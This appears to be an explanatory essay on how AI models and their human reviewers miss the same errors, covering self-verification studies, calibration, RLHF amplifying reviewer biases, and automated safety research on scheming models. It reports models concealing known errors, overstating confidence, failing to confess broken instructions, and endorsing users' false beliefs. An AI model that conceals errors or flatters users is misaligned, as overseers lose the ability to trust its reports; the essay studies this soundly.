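# Errors invisible to both an AI model and its overseers, as a limit on the model's own reports of verifiability

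## What a checkability report is, and four ways an error can meet it

AI models now write proofs, software and research analyses that take an expert hours or days to check. To use that time well, the expert can ask the model which parts of its work people will find hard to verify. The model's answer is a checkability report. Such reports can direct a reviewer to a doubtful step, but they are limited because the model and its reviewers sometimes miss the same errors.

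OpenAI may have encountered an error of this kind in February 2026. On February 5, eleven mathematicians released a challenge called First Proof, which consisted of ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet published. They kept the answers encrypted until February 13. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on February 14. The organisers did not grade entries in this round, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), so the earliest verdicts came from the entrants. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues thought six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated February 20, listed only five as having a high chance of being correct,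 with several others still under review. OpenAI's staff had at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had since persuaded them that it was wrong.

Problem 2 concerns integrals built from two functions, W and V. Roughly, the problem is to determine whether a single W can be fixed in advance so that, for every representation in a large family, some V makes the integral finite and nonzero. The order of these choices matters because the problem is much easier, and mathematicians already know the solution, if W may depend on the representation. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, explains this in the commentary published with the answers to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

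OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how confident the model was in its proof. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, and on some problems picked the best of a few attempts. They kept no clear records of the transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said the training aimed to produce a model that could think for many hours and stay highly confident in its conclusions, but that general goal isn't evidence of the model's confidence in this proof. The model may have missed the flaw, as its reviewers did, or it may have produced signs of doubt that nobody asked for or kept.

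### Two estimates in one report

An overseer, or reviewer, is a person who reviews a model's output, perhaps with tools, and can reject or correct it. Checkability is the probability that a given overseer, with given time and tools, would catch an error in the output if there were one. A checkability report is the model's statement of how checkable all or part of its output is.

A useful report has to combine an estimate of where the output may be wrong with an estimate of whether this particular overseer would notice. If a step contains an error with probability *p*, and the overseer would catch that error with probability *c* (the step's checkability), then an error gets past review with probability *p*(1 − *c*). For example, a routine calculation might have *p* = 10 percent and *c* = 90 percent, while a citation of an obscure theorem might have *p* = 4 percent and *c* = 25 percent. The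 chance of an uncaught error is then 1 percent for the calculation and 3 percent for the citation. The citation deserves more of the overseer's attention, even though the calculation is more than twice as likely to be wrong.

The two estimates are also less separate than they appear in the formula, because *c* is an average over the kinds of error a step might contain. Suppose four in five errors in a step would be slips, which the overseer catches 95 percent of the time, and one in five would be a misremembered theorem, which the overseer catches 10 percent of the time. Checkability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78 percent, but a model that considers only slips will report 95 percent.

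A model can also flag the wrong part of a work. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn because of a gap in the core argument. Both models flagged problems only in Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. An overseer who trusted those flags would have spent the time checking the soundest part of the paper. Both models are now old, and they were reviewing other people's work rather than their own.

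### The four cases

Here, a model is "aware" of an error if it would rate the step as probably wrong when asked about it. The rating depends on how the question is asked. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, First Proof entrants Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report that they lost count of the times a model declared its proof complete. Models found bugs when told to audit with "ruthless rigor", even in attempts at problems they could not solve. With that caveat, an error can fall into any of four cases.

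| | Overseer would catch the error | Overseer would miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Model aware** | A flag saves the overseer time | A flag exposes what review alone would pass |
| **Model unaware** | Review finds what the report left out | Joint miss |

*Aware, caught.* Before the challenge opened, the organisers tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Several attempts at problem 2 let W depend on the representation, and some but not all included a note that this solved a weaker problem. Nelson knew which condition made the problem hard and would have noticed the change even without a note.

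*Aware, missed.* OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) observes that a model sometimes takes a shortcut and still produces an answer that looks right. An overseer reading only the answer would approve it. If the model separately admits the shortcut, the overseer learns something the answer could not have revealed. A checkability report is most useful in this case.

*Unaware, caught.* Google DeepMind entered two versions of a mathematics agent called Aletheia, and both solved problem 2. On problem 7, an automated check rated one version's proof fixable, and the system revised the proof and kept it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts then found the proof critically flawed. It used a multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic, a number that summarises the shape of a space, without justifying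 the finiteness assumption that the rule needs.

*Unaware, missed.* In a joint miss, the model does not flag the error because it has not recognised it, and the overseer does not catch it either. If the model was also highly confident, the error is an unknown unknown, meaning that nothing in the model's own state indicates it. Any example must be a former joint miss, since someone has to find an error before anyone can cite it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes eleven likely examples. OpenAI had released eleven preprints on central problems in mathematics, and a checking tool named OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each. OpenAI's internal model and its internal review had both missed these mistakes. Outside experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision.

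A model can also know of an error and leave it out of its report. The overseer sees the same thing as in a joint miss, a clean report attached to flawed work, but the problem is one of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the truth, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. By these definitions, a model in a joint miss is honest but inaccurate, while a model that conceals a known error has an accurate belief about that error and reports dishonestly.

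The distinction matters because training can reduce concealment. In its confessions work, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own broken instructions and shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on the results, gives figures for five tests of hallucination, the confident statement of made-up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 percent, so it admitted about 93 percent of its hallucinations. In another 11 percent of cases it admitted to a hallucination that had not happened, which means roughly a fifth of its admissions were false alarms. These are good results for honesty, but the researchers caution that models will not confess to behaviour they do not know is wrong, and joint misses consist of such behaviour.

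### Two routes to a joint miss

Sometimes the model and the overseer believe the same false thing. On problem 1, some outputs in the organisers' trials started from the premise that a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a simpler one, the free field measure. This is true in two dimensions but false in three, the case the problem asked about. The model's deduction from the premise was correct. Martin Hairer, who set the problem, noticed that the premise was false. A reviewer who mistakenly thought the two-dimensional result also held in three dimensions would have seen a valid argument from a premise they accepted.

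A model and its reviewer can come to hold the same false belief by relying on the same source. In one run, Armstrong and colleagues saw a model find a very recent write-up that claimed to prove almost exactly the theorem it needed. They suspected that another First Proof entrant had produced it. If such a theorem is false, a reviewer who looks up the citation will still find it stated just as the model stated it.

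Training on human feedback is another source of overlap. Developers ask people to judge a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict their approval, and use its predictions to score the first model's answers during training. If the judges hold a false belief, answers that agree with it can earn high scores.

In the opposite case, the error is so unlike a human one that the reviewer does not recognise it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described this mismatch in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025). People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, their mistakes cluster, and someone who gets calculus wrong will often admit to not knowing it. Institutions have built their checks around these patterns. Schneier and Sanders argued that language models scatter their errors across subjects and sound equally sure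 throughout, so a reviewer who checks less carefully after ten expert pages is relying on an inference that works for people but may fail for models.

Mathematicians who read the First Proof entries had much the same complaint. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the reaction in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury the crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. One attempt at Abouzaid's problem, on surfaces built from flat faces, asserted that one can choose neighbourhoods of the edges that do not overlap neighbourhoods of the vertices. These neighbourhoods must overlap because an edge ends at its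 vertices.

Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes, so that existing safeguards apply. That would probably help with the strange errors. It might do little for shared misconceptions, or even add to them, since people often overlook some of the mistakes they commonly make.

Comparing repeated attempts will often expose a random error, such as a dropped sign, because it appears in one attempt and not in the next. A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. The Euler characteristic fallacy looks systematic, because the organisers saw it in their own trials on problem 7 and Aletheia then made it too. Ten proofs resting on that fallacy would agree with one another, but their agreement would be no evidence that they were correct.

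### Invisible to whom

Whether an error is visible depends on the reader's knowledge and time. Abouzaid knew that the attempt at his problem had a gap because the argument put each vertex and each edge into a standard position and never discussed whether those choices fit together, but he still had to read carefully to find the false step. A reader without his knowledge would have had no reason to keep looking, and even someone who had it might not have got past suspecting a gap in ten minutes.

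Tools also change which errors can be detected. FrontierMath is a set of 350 expert-level problems that specialists wrote so that the research group Epoch AI could mark models' answers right or wrong. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 percent of the set, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

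Liu gives a clearer example, from a proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) and two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, checked an early draft in a total of twelve independent rounds and reported no mistakes. OSVerify, running on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three parts of the argument and proposed repairs. OSVerify has one AI agent propose possible errors and another test each proposal, so the procedure may have mattered more than the underlying model. The example shows that an error can survive twelve checks, but not how often a different kind of check would catch such an error, because Liu co-wrote the proof, counts OSVerify among "our systems" and presents selected successes.

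A checkability figure therefore means little unless we know who the reviewers are, how long they have and what they may use. Measured calibration also depends on the reviewers. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the steps it marks as 90 percent certain should be correct. But graders have to decide which steps are correct, and they can miss errors. If they accept 90 of 100 such steps but 5 of the accepted steps contain errors they missed, the model looks perfectly calibrated to them but is overconfident by five points. If OpenAI's model had put 90 percent confidence on its answer to problem 2, a grader who followed the company's view would have counted that confidence as justified on February 14 and as a mistake by February 20.

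## Whether a model can flag an error it does not know it made

A model has no answer key for its own work, so when it marks a step as doubtful, it relies on a signal it can compute before anyone has checked the step. The mark is useful only if that signal tends to differ between right and wrong steps.

### Signals a model can compute about its own answer

The simplest signal is the probability the model gives its answer. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would write that answer to that question. This probability partly reflects wording, since a true statement in odd phrasing gets a low probability.

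Another method asks the model directly. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, sets out the calculation for a signal that researchers call P(True). A program shows the model the question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, true or false. It then reads the model's raw scores for the next token instead of letting the model write a reply. If *t* is the combined score for the spellings of "True" and *f* is the combined score for the spellings of "False", then

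P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(*f* − *t*)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 3 for "True" gives 95 percent.

A program can measure how well a model's answers agree without asking whether any of them is true. It puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The output can be the share of answers in the largest group or the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share. Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers vary more in meaning.

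In self-critique, the model receives the question, its answer and usually its reasoning, with an instruction to look for mistakes. It writes a verdict, sometimes with a list of suspected flaws. Of these methods, self-critique is the closest to a checkability report, because the model can name a step and give a reason for doubting it. An agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) can also compile its code or run tests, which provides evidence from outside the model.

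There is good evidence that confidence drives what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. When they repeated the questions with an option to abstain, the models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low. The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less when they shifted this activity towards the pattern typical of high confidence and more when they shifted it the other way, although the correct answers had not changed. Abstaining is a kind of flag, and here it depended on the model's confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified.

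### Nineteen answers out of twenty

One of the false premises in the First Proof trials was that a certain measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to the free field measure in three dimensions. Suppose someone asks a model twenty times whether this is true, and it answers yes nineteen times and no once. Resampling then gives 95 percent agreement and a semantic entropy of about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

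In two dimensions the measures are equivalent. If the model also split nineteen to one on the two-dimensional question, the agreement and the entropy would be the same as on the earlier question, because neither calculation depends on which answer is correct. On the earlier question, a majority vote would discard the only correct answer. The 95 percent estimates how often the model will repeat its answer. It also estimates how often the model is right only if answers with this much agreement are right, over many questions, about 95 percent of the time. Taking 2,000 samples instead of 20 would measure the repetition more precisely, but it would not provide any more evidence about whether the answer is correct.

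Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind under a stricter definition. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen random samples all meant the same as the model's default answer. (The wrong answer in the example would pass that test a little under half the time.) They scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so that 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the scores were:

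| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly, since the researchers had selected these errors for their consistency. The declines in the other two signals are more informative because they suggest that a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer also tends to give that answer a high probability and rate it as true.

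Among Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. As model size increased, a growing share of the remaining errors were therefore ones that resampling could not reveal. These models are now old, so the frequencies may not carry over to current ones.

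### The base-rate limit

Let *b* be the share of a model's claims that are wrong, which is the base rate. Let *h* be the share of wrong claims that the model flags and *a* the share of right claims that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged claims that are actually wrong is then

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

A flag depends on the model's internal state, perhaps with some randomness added. If that state is the same on wrong claims as on right ones, any rule for flagging must flag both at the same rate. Then *h* equals *a*, and the formula reduces to *b*. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the model flags 100. On average, 5 of the flagged claims will be wrong, as in a random sample of 100. A stricter threshold would change the number of flags but not their accuracy.

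Flags can do somewhat better when the model's states on wrong claims differ from its states on right claims. If the distributions of these two sets of states overlap by 80 percent, *h* can exceed *a* by at most 20 percentage points.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves a related result, using the example of a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model should report the conclusion in a possible world where the study exists and decline to answer in one where it doesn't. Suppose the model must do the right thing in each world with a probability of at least 1 − ε. A model that sees only the question behaves identically in both worlds, so its probabilities of answering and of declining would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε). This is impossible when ε is below one half, because the sum would be more than 1. The model can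 avoid the problem by looking the study up, because its state then depends on which world it is in.

OpenAI's confession training rewards a model for reporting honestly on what it did, so it cannot help a model that has misunderstood its instructions and does not know it broke them. On tests designed to induce misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in only 4.4 percent of cases. According to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, the most common reason for a failed confession was confusion rather than deception.

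The limit holds in full only if none of the differences in a model's state from one claim to the next correlate with being wrong. This is a demanding condition, since the state always differs, if only because the claims are about different things. Mason and Anand's measurements show how far a model can be from meeting it. They asked four small models how confident they were in their answers, and confidence was highest on plausible fabrications, such as replies about a syndrome with an invented name. The AUROC of this stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than chance but still informative, because anyone who knew about the inversion could reverse the ranking and turn 0.28 into 0.72. The spread of the models' next-token probabilities did better still, at 0.76, so the computation contained information about errors that the stated confidence did not reflect. Only experiments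 can show how close a given model comes to the limit.

### Tests of models checking their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten models as agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs each. They used language models to read the records and find the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was right before the agent began to repair it.

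The agents checked their solutions 99.5 percent of the time. When a check indicated an error, there was one in 93 percent of cases, but the checks caught only 61 percent of the wrong solutions. Solutions that passed the agent's own check were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent of all first solutions, so passing was some evidence that a solution was right.

Of every 100 first solutions from GPT-5.5, about 49 were right and 51 were wrong. Its checks passed about 45 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, so 64 percent of the solutions that passed were right. These figures slightly overstate how well the agents caught errors, because the labelling instructions counted an error as exposed if a check's output visibly contradicted the task, even when the agent did not notice at first.

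The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 exposed between 49 and 58 percent of their wrong solutions, while six weaker Qwen models exposed between 63 and 72 percent. This is likely because strong models avoid the errors that a quick test would reveal and are left with subtler ones, although Luo and colleagues did not test this. If the pattern holds for the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released, those models will make fewer errors, but their own checks will miss a larger share.

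Models that only look again at the same evidence have done worse than these agents, which could run programs. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers.

Some of that could be leniency. To separate leniency from a tendency to accept one's own mistakes, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, and hid which model had written them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how acceptable each model's errors were to judges in general, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that would accept half of the wrong answers from other models would therefore accept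 about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

When the models re-solved a question they had answered wrong, without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79 percent of cases. Asking a narrower question worked somewhat better. In this test, the model was asked to look for one visible feature on which its old and new answers disagreed, without seeing either answer. This overturned 24 percent of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, and 12 percent of the right ones.

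A model's ability to flag an error may also depend on the kind of error. Phalod compared P(True) with simple probability scores on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.89. By answering only when P(True) was high enough, the model could have answered 46 percent of the questions with an error rate of 10 percent. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.67, and the model could have answered 0.3 percent of the questions at the same error rate. This difference is what one would expect if a model can notice a slip in its reasoning more easily than a falsehood it has learned, but the tests differ in several ways, so the results do not prove that misconceptions are the cause.

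Better instructions help only a little. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that recall rose from 55 percent with ordinary self-critique to 59 percent when the model first planned specific questions about its response. Training helps more. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practising that task. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on demonstrations in which a stronger model checked and repaired Qwen's work, and Qwen's success rate rose from 46 to 63 percent. They kept only demonstrations that ended in a solution the official tests accepted. Such training can teach a model to find the errors that the tests detect, but it doesn't correct for those they miss.

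### Hard2Verify and the contrary finding

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models verify their own proof steps more reliably than they produce them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 of these solutions. They marked 780 steps wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake or depended on an earlier one. Each model then judged its own steps. On all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of them accurately than it had written correctly.

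This is evidence that models can see some of their own errors, but a model can score higher at judging steps than at writing them and still miss many errors. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had written correctly, so its scores for judging and writing would be equal. To do better at judging, it only needs to flag more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose 58 of 100 steps are right, and the model flags 20 of the 42 wrong steps and 5 of the right ones. It has judged 73 steps correctly but still approved 22 wrong ones. The grading rule may also help, since a model that finds one early mistake can correctly reject every step built on it. Hard2Verify is therefore compatible with the high miss rates in the other studies.

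The models also differed a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved nearly everything, as did the weaker verifiers among the 29 in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. Raising the reasoning setting of the open model gpt-oss-120B from lowest to highest increased its score from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among as many as sixteen quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

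This benchmark treats the experts' labels as correct. The experts had official solutions to consult, and three rounds of review followed the first grading, so the labels are probably good. But any error the experts overlooked counts as a correct step, so the model's score would rise if it missed the same error.

### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing what

A model that cannot point to its errors may still have good reason to think it has made some. This situation resembles the preface paradox, which Makinson (1965) introduced in *The Paradox of the Preface*. An author believes every statement in a new book, but readers and reviewers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so it is also reasonable for the author to believe that the new one contains a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems rational. Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief can be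 rational even though the set as a whole is not. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) took one lesson to be that combining many separately acceptable conclusions into one is unreliable.

If a report makes 100 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A model can therefore state 99 percent confidence in every claim and also warn, without contradiction, that the report probably contains a mistake.

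The warning depends heavily on how likely each claim is to be true, and also on whether the claims are independent. If each claim is really 97 percent likely to be true, the chance of at least one error rises to 95 percent. If a hundred claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, are all true or all false depending on one premise, the chance of any error is only 1 percent, but an error would mean that every claim is wrong.

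Such a warning is valuable to an overseer who must accept or reject a whole proof, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistake. If one of 100 claims is wrong, an overseer who checks ten at random has a 10 percent chance of checking that one. The preface warning stays within the base-rate limit because the model is reporting the base rate.

A model can make its warning more specific by using a reference class, a group of similar cases whose known error rate gives an estimate of the risk in a new one. It might warn that arguments extending a two-dimensional result to three dimensions often fail, even with no sign that this particular argument fails. Suppose a work has 1,000 steps, of which 100 are of this kind. If 20 of those 100 are wrong, along with 9 of the other 900, flagging all 100 would cover 20 of the 29 errors. One flag in five would be correct, compared with about one in 34 if the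 model flagged steps at random. The base-rate limit still applies inside the class, where the model cannot tell the 20 wrong steps from the 80 right ones.

Mason and Anand tried a simple version of this. The spread of next-token probabilities was misleading for citations, because their models produced fabricated references more fluently than real ones. They therefore treated citations as a separate class and looked them up. When they could verify 30 percent of outputs, this raised overall accuracy from 90.2 to 91.8 percent. When they could verify only 10 percent, it did slightly worse than using the spread alone.

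### Where the error rates come from

Makinson's author expects mistakes because people found mistakes in the earlier books. Any error rate for a reference class likewise depends on somebody having found and recorded the errors. The recorded rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers caught, and that share varies between classes.

In the earlier example, the overseer would catch 90 percent of errors in a routine calculation but only 25 percent of errors in a citation of an obscure theorem.

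| | Routine calculation | Citation of an obscure theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 10% | 4% |
| Steps with an error on record | 9% | 1% |
| Steps with an error left after review | 1% | 3% |

A model that relied on the record would rate the calculation as nine times as risky as the citation, but after review the citation is three times as likely as the calculation to still contain an error. The distortion is greatest when all the reviewers share a misconception, because they catch none of the errors it causes, and a class full of those errors looks free of risk.

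Dividing the recorded rate by the share of errors caught would correct this, since 1 percent divided by 25 percent gives the true 4 percent. But that share is unknown and can't be calculated from the record of found errors. Mason and Anand had the same problem grading their own experiment, even though they had built half of their questions to have no correct answer. Their first automatic grader was right only 69 percent of the time. A second grader, which combined programmed checks with a language model, agreed with one of the two researchers on 75 of 80 sampled items, but any mistake that the researcher and the grader both made would count as an agreement.

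A model can still use reference classes to warn an overseer about errors the overseer would miss, provided that someone else has caught similar ones. For example, experts have repeatedly found proofs that use the multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic without justifying its finiteness assumption. A model could tell a reader with no background in topology to get that assumption checked wherever the rule appears, even if the model does not know whether this use is sound. It could not give such a warning about a fallacy that every expert had overlooked. Before the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath in May 2026, an error rate based on the known faults in its problems would have omitted those the review later exposed, and a rate calculated today omits any that the review missed.

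## How training on human judgments can pass on reviewers' mistakes

Developers use reviewers' verdicts to train models as well as to measure error rates. When reviewers miss an error, they rate flawed work as good, and a model trained on their verdicts may repeat the error.

### Learning what reviewers approve

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether reviewers will accept a step in a proof. Let *m* be the probability of acceptance that the model predicts. A common training penalty is −ln *m* if the reviewers accept the step and −ln(1 − *m*) if they reject it. If they accept a share *q* of steps like this one, the average penalty is

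−*q* ln *m* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *m*).

This penalty is smallest when the model's prediction, *m*, equals the probability of approval, *q*. The prediction therefore approaches *q* if the model has enough verdicts to learn from and enough capacity to tell one kind of step from another. Whether the step is correct affects the penalty only by affecting the verdict.

The gap between approval and truth is easy to calculate if reviewers accept every correct step. As before, let *p* be the probability of an error and *c* the probability that the reviewers would catch it. Then

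*q* = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

The step is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the model overstates this probability by *p*(1 − *c*), the chance of an uncaught error. In the earlier example of an obscure theorem, 96 percent of citations were correct and reviewers caught a quarter of the errors. They would approve 99 percent of the citations, so the model would learn to predict that figure. The reviewers would see its confidence as perfectly calibrated, but it would be three percentage points too high. For the routine calculation, where reviewers catch nine errors in ten, it would be only one point too high.

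For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model training described earlier, chatbot developers more often ask raters to compare two answers. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability that raters will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

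Equal scores give 50 percent. Suppose A and B are equally good, and raters with no bias would choose each half the time. Chance variation in 100 comparisons would typically move the result by about 5 points, and in 10,000 comparisons by about half a point. Random errors average out in this way. (Careless clicking also pulls a strong preference towards 50 percent, but it doesn't reverse the preference.)

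Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a fifth of the ratings come from conditions that make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose A over B. The overall preference for A rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50 to 53 percent, and the gap between the scores of A and B becomes ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. More ratings only make the estimate of that 53 percent more precise. The paper is about the effects of stress on raters, but the arithmetic is the same if a false belief held by a fifth of the raters causes the same shift towards A.

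Training can then enlarge the raters' three-point lean. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, and λ is the strength of that penalty. In the ideal case, a change of 0.12 in the score gap multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^(0.12/λ). If the chatbot was equally likely to produce either answer before training, it now chooses A over B 77 percent of the time when λ is 0.1, a lean of 27 points. When λ is 0.05, it chooses A 92 percent of the time, a lean of 42 points.

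In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions to which a user had attached such a belief, and for each they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer endorsed the false belief more often on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest.

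The feedback favoured the truth in most cases, and where it did, optimising for it helped. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from shared misconceptions. Raters may favour an answer that endorses the user's false belief because they hold the same belief, or because agreeing seems kinder even when they know the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared beliefs have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

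### The errors left after correction

Training on verdicts also makes the errors that reviewers tend to miss a larger share of the total. Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors. Seventy are of a kind that reviewers catch 80 percent of the time, and thirty are of a kind they catch 10 percent of the time. Each round of training removes the errors that reviewers caught and leaves the rest.

| | Easier to catch | Harder to catch | Total | Share reviewers would catch |
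|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 100 | 59% |
| After one round | 14 | 27 | 41 | 34% |
| After two rounds | 2.8 | 24.3 | 27.1 | 17% |

After two rounds, about 27 errors remain, and 90 percent of them are of the harder kind. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but their average catch rate has fallen from 59 to 17 percent.

The training still helped, reducing the number of errors that would get past a review from 41 to about 22. But people may judge the new model by their experience with the old one. In the next review they would find about five errors. If they assumed they were still catching 59 percent, they would conclude that about three remained, when the true number is about 22. The errors they missed would also distort a record of which kinds of work are easy to check.

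In real training, a model that people have corrected on one fallacy may also stop committing related ones that nobody noticed, in which case the harder errors fall faster than in the table. Training can also create errors. If reviewers prefer a confident citation to an admission that a step is missing, the model will learn to produce confident citations instead.

### Bowkis and colleagues on automated safety research

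In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, apply this reasoning to plans for AI agents to research the safety of their successors. In these plans, agents and people gather evidence on whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, expressed as an estimated probability. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the work.

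The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about a different, more capable model. If people train agents on their own judgments of such tasks, the agents will make systematic mistakes, and human reviewers are unlikely to catch them.

People make such mistakes in their own research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to find. One is optimisation pressure, because the errors that remain after training on approval tend to be those that reviewers miss. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could fix this in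 seconds but might never think to look at the file name. Agents may also produce more research than people can read carefully, or arguments that people cannot follow.

Even if every paper is sound, they may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose scheming seems as likely as not at first, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of what drives the model's behaviour, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5 percent, fifty times as high. Someone who checked each paper separately could find nothing wrong with any of them.

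Scientists have often recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after the Michelson-Morley experiment and special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research has less opportunity to correct such mistakes, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was wrong.

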